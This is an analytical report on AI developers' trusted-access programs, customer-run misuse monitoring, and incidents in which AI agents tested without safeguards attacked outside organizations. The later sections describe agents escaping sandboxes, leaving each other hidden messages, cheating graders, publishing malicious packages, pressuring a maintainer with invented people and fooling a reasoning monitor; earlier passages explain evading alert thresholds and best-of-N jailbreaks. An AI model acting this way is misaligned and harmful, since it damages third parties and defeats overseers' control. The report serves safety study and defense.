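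| Arrangement | What the customer can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Use a tool without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open for Defense Access only |
| Unconstrained product | Anything more, such as prompting the model | Not yet available |

OpenAI's partner program allows roughly the first two. OpenAI describes products that give customers "curated outputs" and services in which the partner's trained staff operate the model. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* also reported that direct access to the model stays with the partners.

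In a managed service, the firm's employees act as an extra safeguard, because a person reads each result before the customer does. But a customer might fool them into attacking a competitor by ordering a penetration test of the competitor's network. Anthropic limits managed services to code and systems that the customer owns or operates, so the firm has to verify that the customer owns or operates the target. For a website, it could ask the customer to publish a random code on the site, which only someone who controls the site can do. Verifying an internal factory network takes more work, such as a site visit and a signature from the person in charge.

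A constrained product is riskier than it looks if customers can choose what it examines. A scanner that reports only the location and severity of each flaw, without attack code, still gives someone who scans stolen source code a list of places to attack. Reviewers should ask what a malicious customer could learn from the output, as well as whether that customer can talk to the model.

### Approvals that go wrong

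In 2026 OpenAI removed a number of individual researchers and other users from Daybreak Blue because of its own mistake. By OpenAI's account, it corrected a technical issue in its verification process, withdrew access from the affected accounts and apologized. It emailed users to tell them to verify again. It reviewed their new applications under the rules then in force and did not guarantee they would regain access.

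If the fault could have let in people who should have failed verification, withdrawing access immediately was the cautious choice. But honest users lost access because of an error they didn't make, and some may have been in the middle of fixing something. A developer could give users with a long, clean record a few days to verify again before cutting them off. That would be reasonable for help with defensive work, but much less so for access that could lead to irreversible harm within those few days.

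Applicants who fail OpenAI's identity check have little recourse, because support staff can't overrule the result or explain which part of the check failed. Withholding the explanation keeps fraudsters from using it to improve their next attempt, but it also means that an honest person with an unusual passport doesn't know what went wrong. Having a human reviewer re-examine failed applications would help such people without revealing how the check works.

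OpenAI doesn't accept applications from anyone under 18 or from people in some regions, and individuals need a paid plan. Freelance penetration testers can't apply for the higher tiers at either company, however good their record is. Cost is also a barrier. To help lower it, OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized access for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States.

The speed of approval may matter most. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and its reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. An organization that discovers an intruder needs help immediately, as Hugging Face did in July. Organizations can avoid the wait by applying before they need access, but many small ones won't, so developers should also offer quick, temporary approval for emergencies, limited to investigating and repairing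 the organization's own systems.

### Access for biologists

Trusted access for biology is newer and narrower. In September Anthropic announced an access program developed with the US government (Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*). Life scientists at vetted organizations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

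OpenAI limits its equivalent to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with it. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says OpenAI reviews biosafety and security controls, among other signs of good governance, before it grants a less restricted version of its services. OpenAI calls this approach conservative and accepts that its standard safeguards hinder some beneficial research.

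The difference from cybersecurity, where an individual can get access with an ID and a hardware key, is mostly justified. A single leaked answer about a pathogen could contribute to irreversible harm, so it is worth shutting out many more honest people to exclude one dishonest one. Institutions also have safety committees and locked laboratories, so the developer can inspect more than a person's identity. But requiring an existing service agreement excludes institutions that aren't already customers, even though a careful university laboratory is no riskier without one.

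In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, published a framework for managed access to specialized biological AI tools, such as models that design proteins. Managed access means matching what people can use to who they are and what they need it for. University groups build many of these tools, and managing access is harder for them than for a large AI company because they may have nobody to check applicants. They also often publish the weights, after which no one can manage access. A group that wants to manage access has to decide before publication to run the tool on its own servers or find a trusted institution to do so.

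### Whether defenders benefit

Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. That is a large number, even if the partners would have found some of them with other tools. The count is a weaker measure of protection, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

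OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. Together the flaws let an attacker corrupt memory and escape one of the browser's protective barriers, and Google issued a fix after OpenAI reported them. The staff also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges. These results show that the model is useful to experts, but OpenAI could have obtained them without giving outsiders access.

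Evidence from outside users is more limited. In a testimonial that OpenAI chose for its announcement, Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said the model needed less than a day for jobs that earlier models had failed to finish over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI believes this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Many defenders may therefore lose little by staying in Blue.

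Anthropic could run a better test with little extra work because it already has more applicants for Red Team Access than it can review on time. If it gave access to equally qualified applicants in random order, it could compare how many flaws the early and late groups fixed while the late group was waiting. The difference would show what access adds to the tools defenders already have.

Abuse is harder to measure than benefit, because someone who steals a penetration tester's account sends requests that look like penetration testing. Even if none of 2,000 approved organizations misused their access in a year, the true rate could still be up to about three cases a year in a group that size, by the rule of three. Developers could make these programs much easier to judge by publishing how many approved accounts they have closed for theft or misuse, and how long each case went unnoticed.

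### Governments and armed forces

A military hacking unit can pass every check described so far. The developer knows who it is, its logins may be more secure than any company's, and its government has authorized the work. The developer still has to decide whether to help, because the purpose of the operation may be to damage an enemy's power supply.

Governments also test their own defenses, which raises fewer problems. Anthropic accepts applications from government red teams if someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This condition rules out attacks on another country's network, because the people with authority over that network would not agree.

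An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed what the company considered when assessing such customers: the nature of the applicant's work, whether Anthropic could verify the applicant, the legal environment, whom the work was ultimately for, and the tier. Anthropic was more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because of the higher risk that they would pass on or repurpose the capability. It also considered whether someone could compel an organization to hand over its access. A contractor may sincerely promise to do only defensive work and then receive an order from its government. The current page no longer lists these factors, which makes it harder for such a contractor to predict the outcome of its application.

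Public bodies already have access. OpenAI says Daybreak's users include defense organizations and law enforcement agencies. SiliconANGLE cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026 was entirely about how the department could use Claude. The department wanted to be free to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

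The department replied that it had no interest in doing either, that the law already governed such matters, and that a supplier should not dictate terms for military operations. The argument is partly democratic, since voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company, and partly practical, since a commander can't rely on a tool whose maker may object during an operation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a February statement that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind, because the government can legally buy scattered records of people's movements and browsing, and AI can now combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law offers less protection than it did when nobody could analyze so much data.

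At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors' use of its products. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while a separate case was pending. Despite the conflict, Anthropic and the US government now review applications for Specialized Access together.

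OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department as the dispute came to a head. One developer's refusal may therefore affect which model the military uses more than how the military uses it, unless other developers insist on similar limits. Restrictions on use are also hard to enforce on classified networks, where the developer may be unable to see what users ask. An inspector with a security clearance could check the logs against a written list of permitted uses, giving the developer independent evidence of compliance while keeping the military's information secret.

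## Replacing the provider's monitoring with the customer's

A developer may be unable to see what users ask in business deployments as well as on classified networks. Many businesses use AI models under zero data retention, which means the provider checks each request as it arrives, answers it and keeps no copy. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped allowing zero data retention for its most capable models. By the end of November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had systems that search for misuse across many conversations while the customer keeps the text.

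### What stored conversations reveal

A filter that checks each request separately can't detect a pattern across requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. The filter lets the successful version through as harmless, but anyone who sees it alongside the failed ones can recognize the attack.

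Attackers can also split a job into innocent-looking parts. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that in an attack on roughly 50 organizations, which Anthropic documented in September, an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys between sessions.

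How long the provider needs to store conversations depends on how patient attackers are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software raises an alert when an account sends ten suspicious requests within a certain period. An attacker who knows this can send nine per period without triggering the alert. That is about 3,300 suspicious requests a year if the period is one day, but only about 110 if it is 30 days. Anthropic chose 30 days, though Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company never argued that detection requires exactly that long.

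The rule first applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on every cloud platform that offered them. Anthropic's staff could read a conversation only in limited cases, for example after software had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

### Why banks, hospitals and law firms objected

Those limits didn't solve the problem for regulated companies. A bank that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Many firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They accepted that a person should review suspicious conversations, but the reviewer had to be on their own staff. InfoQ (2026) described a similar difficulty for teams that had chosen Amazon's Bedrock service for running AI models because it kept their data inside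 Amazon's cloud.

Hackers can steal stored data, and courts can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes how this happened to OpenAI after the New York Times sued it over copyright. The court made the company keep conversations that it would otherwise have erased, even those that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI said this did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it never had their data.

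According to the same article, many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions, also declined because it did not want to expose those questions. Its refusal meant that the safeguard also harmed safety in one way, by leaving the public with one fewer independent test of the model.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced its answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September 2026, after working on the design with more than 100 customers. It opened a public beta to eligible organizations on 23 November.

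The system still stores prompts and responses for 30 days, but in the customer's own Amazon or Google cloud storage account. The customer holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the audit log. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the records can also include the model's reasoning, and that they are in a format even the customer's staff can't read directly.

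Anthropic's software then searches the records for patterns. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service runs "occasional 15-minute scans" (*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the software looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. It can also flag an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, for instance by breaking into an internal database.

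When the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which in this system means an alert rather than the structured argument described earlier. The alert contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged conversations, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. The customer's security team reviews those conversations, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the conversations.

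The encryption keys prevent Anthropic's employees from reading the conversations, but the scanning software has to decrypt the text, so a flaw in that software could expose it. Coverage is also incomplete. Exame reports that on Anthropic's own platform it applies to requests sent through the main programming interface but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch job results or sessions in Anthropic's service for running agents. Microsoft's cloud is not yet supported.

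### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI, by contrast, had kept offering zero data retention on its most capable models. In August it previewed an addition, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it as a way to find patterns across related interactions without giving the company's staff the content.

| | Anthropic's system | OpenAI's system |
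|---|---|---|
| Status in late November 2026 | Public beta for eligible customers | Listed in the developer documentation as an option for approved customers |
| Where the text is | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's storage, or OpenAI's in encrypted form |
| What the developer receives | An alert and monitoring data, without the text | The category and severity of the alert |
| Who investigates | The customer, which reports back | The customer, which may share text to appeal |

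The documentation shows that OpenAI now offers the system, but not how many customers use it. It still lists zero data retention without the new processing as a separate option. Customers who choose that older version appear to get only checks on individual requests, which miss the attacks described above.

A cheaper compromise is to store only the requests that a filter flags as suspicious. Amazon Web Services does this for most OpenAI models on Bedrock but stores all traffic for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Flagged requests are enough to reveal someone who repeatedly triggers the filter, but not an attack in which every request looks harmless, because none of those requests is stored.

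In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says that OpenAI's design is entirely feasible and that the difficulty is verifying it. Customers have to trust that the software reports only what OpenAI says it does, and OpenAI has to trust that the software is still running properly on a customer's records. Remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software a computer is running, might help. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads this kind of work at OpenAI, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges.

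### Which threats the exchange covers

The customer is probably better than the provider at dealing with a stolen account. If a penetration tester's account requests attack code at three in the morning, an outside reviewer can't easily tell whether the tester is working late or someone else is using the account. The customer can call the tester and ask. It can also disconnect a runaway agent from its own internal systems, which Anthropic can't do. Speed matters in both cases, and neither company has said publicly how quickly its scans catch a new pattern.

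The exchange works much less well if the customer is the wrongdoer. A criminal who sets up a front company and passes the provider's checks would receive the alerts about their own attack. Even if the alerts contained no text, the criminal could use the ID numbers to see which conversations triggered them and learn to avoid detection.

In a hypothetical example, the monitoring software flags 80% of serious misuse, whether the provider or the customer holds the records. The provider's reviewers stop 75% of what it flags. The customer's team stops 95% of flagged account thefts, but none of the flagged misuse that the customer itself is responsible for.

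| Who is responsible | Share of cases | Stopped by the provider's review | Stopped by the customer's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account thief | 85% | 60% | 76% |
| Customer | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| All cases | 100% | 60% | about 65% |

Here the exchange slightly improves protection overall. It would reduce protection if customers were responsible for more than about 21% of cases, or if their teams stopped fewer than about 88% of the flagged thefts. A large bank with a night shift may well stop 88%, but a company whose only security employee has other duties probably won't.

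The provider can limit the damage by acting on the alerts it receives. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company's enforcement systems still apply to customers with zero retention, and OpenAI says it can use its alerts to decide whether to act. AWS may suspend customers who don't answer its questions about suspected abuse. But a provider that sees only a label such as "cyberattack, severe" may cut off a hospital because of a false alarm. It would be safer to suspend the account involved first, and the whole organization only if nobody responds or the alerts continue.

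OpenAI can also go further. According to its documentation, it may withdraw zero retention from a specific customer when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. Staff may then read conversations that classifiers have flagged. This deals directly with a malicious customer, except that OpenAI promises written notice in advance, which gives the customer time to stop or move elsewhere. The notice still has some value because an attacker who leaves loses access to the model.

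Patterns that span several customers are the hardest to detect once customers do their own monitoring. Suppose an attacker has stolen accounts at 20 companies and sends ten suspicious requests through each, while the monitoring software needs 50 to raise an alert. The software would catch the attacker if one provider stored all 200 requests together, but not if each company stored only its own ten. Anthropic says that detection requires comparing activity "across time and accounts", but it doesn't say in its announcement whether the new system can compare different customers' accounts.

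Some of this protection was already missing on AWS, which says it does not share the conversations it stores with the companies that make the models, so Anthropic could not combine them with its own records. The provider can also recover part of what it loses. When one customer confirms an attack, Anthropic could write a detection rule for it and run the rule on every customer's last 30 days of records. This would catch an attacker who repeats a known method at another company, but not one who uses a new method only a little at each company.

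### Zero retention before the replacement was ready

Anthropic announced its new system in September, before customers could use it. In the meantime, the company let eligible customers have zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and later on Fable 5.2. This exemption was temporary (on Bedrock, it runs until 31 December 2026) and covered customers' own internal applications, although Anthropic also allowed certain products to extend it to their business customers. Filters on individual requests stayed on, and Anthropic could withdraw the exemption after misuse.

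There was a reasonable case for relying on the customer's monitoring instead of the provider's. Large regulated firms already monitor their employees, and strangers usually can't reach a bank's internal tools. Customers could also get zero data retention from OpenAI. If they had switched, Anthropic would have lost their business and still had no record of their requests.

The case against it comes largely from Anthropic itself. In an August risk report, the company called the 30-day rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Less than a month later, it waived the rule for some customers with no equivalent in place. It also said that some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, so a customer's good reputation gives little assurance against misuse.

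In the earlier example of a group with 2,000 seats, 0.2 bad users a year got past the filter. If reviewing stored conversations would have stopped half of them, going without that review from September through December lets through about 0.03 more. That is small for one customer but adds up to about three across 100 customers of that size. Four months of useful work at 100 companies might justify three more scams, but it would not justify three more people getting help with a pathogen.

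The exemption is harder to defend for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also let some members of its Cyber Verification Program use that model without retention until the new system was available. These customers had passed stricter checks but had fewer filters, so a thief who got past the login would have faced few other safeguards. This period may have been short, since the model came out only two weeks before the beta opened.

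Anthropic could have reduced the risk by requiring exempt customers to save their own conversations from the first day, in ordinary cloud storage encrypted with their own keys. Once the scanning software was ready, it could have searched the previous 30 days of conversations. That would have been too late for quick attacks but might have exposed slow ones, and Anthropic would still not have held any of the data.

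### Questions to ask before accepting a substitute

A reviewer deciding whether a customer's monitoring can replace the provider's should ask for written answers to these questions.

1. Does the software see all of the customer's use, including files, batch jobs and agents? An attacker will look for the part it doesn't cover.
2. Could the person who receives the alerts be the attacker? At least one recipient should work outside the team that uses the model.
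3. What happens if nobody responds? The contract should set a deadline, after which the provider suspends the account.
4. Can the customer disable the monitoring? Whoever controls the storage and the keys may be able to delete records or lock the software out, so the provider should treat missing records as an alert.
5. What does the provider still keep? CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* suggests asking about metadata and safety signals as well as prompts, and about which countries' authorities can reach them.
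6. Which attacks would only the provider have noticed? If the answer includes attacks spread over several customers, someone has to estimate how much harm they could do.
7. Has anyone tested the whole process, from the first suspicious request to the closed account? The provider can have testers imitate a thief at unannounced times and count how often the customer stops them before they finish. Even if the customer stops all of 60 such tests, by the rule of three it could still be missing up to 5% of similar attacks.
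8. Will the substitute pass that test before the provider deletes its own records and stops collecting new ones?

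## What happened when safeguards were switched off for testing

Customers who do their own monitoring usually keep the provider's filters, but evaluators testing how well a model can hack often switch them off and rely on isolation to keep the model away from real systems. In 2026, that isolation failed in tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and AISI deliberately left internet access on in another test. In all three cases, models attacked people or organizations not involved in the tests.

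### Why evaluators switch the filters off

Developers need to know what a model can do without its filters because a jailbreak or a stolen account may give someone those abilities, and safeguards have to be strong enough to handle that case. OpenAI (2026) said it ran its test without the usual classifiers to estimate the models' maximum hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* gives a similar reason and adds that the institute allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it.

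Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Because the model has instructions to attack, the evaluators have to make sure it attacks only the practice system.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to exploit flaws in software. It had turned off its production classifiers and reduced the models' refusals. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests also lacked the automatic review of risky actions that protects its customers and the monitors that read models' written reasoning during much of its other internal work. OpenAI relied on an environment that was sealed except for an internal service from which the models could install software packages.

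The models got out through previously unknown flaws in that service. There had been warnings in May and June, when agents in training runs used the service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. Staff rebuilt the service, unintentionally erasing the messages, and resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

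Some agents then looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems. On 11 July they began running code on Hugging Face's servers. Over the next few days they spread to dozens of those servers, took a limited amount of private data, and collected passwords and keys. They also used four accounts on four other services. By 19 July they had full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

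Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face, and staff connected the alert to the intrusion the next day. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

The break-in didn't improve the models' scores. Most agents had already gotten the flag by cheating. They had read the published version of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the flag, but OpenAI's version of the grader didn't. The hardest tasks drove much of the activity. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

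OpenAI later found that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A monitor that only alerts staff doesn't hide what a model can do, so OpenAI could have run one without spoiling the measurement. Measuring a model's full ability justifies removing only the safeguards that would change the result. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have kept the standard ChatGPT software and system prompt, which can make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer but might also have changed the scores.

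### Anthropic searches its old test records

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking whether the same thing had happened to its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents across six of those runs.

The usual classifiers and monitoring were off, though the models still had their safety training. Anthropic assumed that the test environments, built by the security firm Irregular, had no internet connection, and it told the models so. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the environments.

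In four of the runs, the made-up company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. The model broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized that the system was real but continued.

In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

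The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and nobody had noticed any of them, including the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July. Another developer's models ran in the same faulty environments. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website during Irregular's tests, again because the site shared a name with a fictional target.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident that its review had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems, but the first search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the real company's records, so the harm went beyond copied data.

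Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor guide to what a model will do with internet access, because many of the runs may never have had it. AISI's test gives a more useful rate, since every run could reach the internet.

### AISI leaves the internet on

AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. It had the developers' classifiers switched off and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. Virtual machines kept the agents out of AISI's own systems. To protect everyone else, AISI relied on the models to stay within the exercise. The instructions named the networks to attack and several systems to leave alone, according to OpenAI, but included no rule about using the internet.

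Agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

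The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff shut the runs down within about an hour. The test itself had no monitor. A week before the alert, AISI had published a finding that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so it had reason to expect trouble. AISI conceded that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It has since searched about 40,000 older test records for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

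### Reasoning that favored finishing the task

In July, Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was more critical of both the company and its models. Anthropic said it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It also said the models had shown motivated reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

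The September assessment tested these ideas by replaying parts of the incidents. Mythos 5 clearly labeled what it was seeing as signs of the real internet in about 1% of its actions during the original run. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. The model could recognize the evidence but seldom did so during the task. Anthropic regretted making strong claims in July about what its models believed, based only on what they had written.

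Researchers also edited the record at the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went on acting outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only a blunt statement that the system was live and public stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

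Reminders of the rules worked better, but they became less effective as the model continued. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing in its record was an instruction to touch only the systems named in its task, but in 40% when that instruction came three turns earlier.

The research model's decision to stop in July was mostly luck, although it had looked like the most encouraging part of the story. In replays from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

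### AISI's replays

In an October investigation for AISI, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the attack on the open-source project. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while software simulated the outside world, so nobody was at risk.

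The model continued the attack in every replay the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. But when they stopped and asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to usually answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. A developer who asks a model whether it would do something harmful may therefore learn very little about what it does on a long task.

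The researchers also tried adding a section that told the model not to attack. This stopped most of the attacks, whereas facts about the target had stopped none. The model still attacked in three of 25 replays, and with so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Next, the team built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models behaved the same way. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the runs where it did not, the main reason it stated in its reasoning.

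| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

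GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but I would not trust them equally. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so it might try an easier one. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated that the test's responses were fabricated.

The low scores of Anthropic's newer models may also make them look safer than they are. Mythos 5 considered whether its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs, while the newer models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from recognizing the test. The size of the improvement also depends on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of a faulty capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is far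 above their rates in AISI's test.

Anthropic ran its own replays of the UK incident. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Arghire reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) that Anthropic called the behavior severe.

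### Where the conduct may have come from

Neither company has found a single cause, but both suspect training tasks that rewarded cheating. OpenAI saw complex cheating increase during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident. In the spring, before its incidents were discovered, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as tasks that a model could cheat on or could not complete.

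To test the idea directly, Anthropic then trained a model on 80 environments that Anthropic knew were open to cheating and ran it through simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model was willing to break out of its environment and attack other companies' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not go nearly as far. The experiment shows that such training can produce this kind of conduct, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

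### Outside investigators

Most of this evidence comes from the organizations whose tests went wrong. Anthropic's first account was too favorable to its models, which is a good reason for someone else to check its later accounts.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, is involved in all three cases. It investigated the models' conduct in the OpenAI incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and the two published their own report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. AISI is giving METR its records of the UK incident.

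### How to test without filters more safely

By the end of August, Anthropic had asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices that Anthropic also follows. Each practice addresses something that went wrong in the summer.

Evaluators should verify the isolation before every evaluation. By default, the only outside connection should be to the model. Anthropic also wants evaluators to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment. This would be a good test of openings like OpenAI's package service, which people may overlook because they were added on purpose. AISI used to allow internet access by default, but now requires staff to justify it for each test.

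Prompts should state which targets and actions are allowed, and should phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because an instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open. The statement would then be false, and would give the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. It would also make sense to repeat the limits during a long run, since the effect of reminders faded within a few turns.

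Evaluators should confirm that each task has a solution and that its target is online. The research model began looking for other targets after its own had shut down. In replays, Anthropic told the model it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, and it always did so within four turns of losing the target. Some of the hardest tests include unsolved tasks, and dropping them would make it harder to measure the best models. Evaluators could keep those tasks with less risk if they gave models a way to give up.

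Finally, a monitor should watch each run as it happens and be able to end it. Anthropic's new classifier blocks a suspected escape before the action takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Half an hour may be too long, because 15 systems ran Mythos 5's package in about an hour. Stopping a test before investigating the alert does little harm, since evaluators can run the task again after a false alarm.

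The monitor also needs to be hard to mislead. Anthropic checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Its live monitors reliably caught such behavior, and Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three. But a monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. This is a common-cause failure, since the same bad argument led the model to misbehave and the monitor to miss it. A rule that ends the run whenever a supposedly sealed environment contacts an outside address doesn't depend on any model's reasoning.

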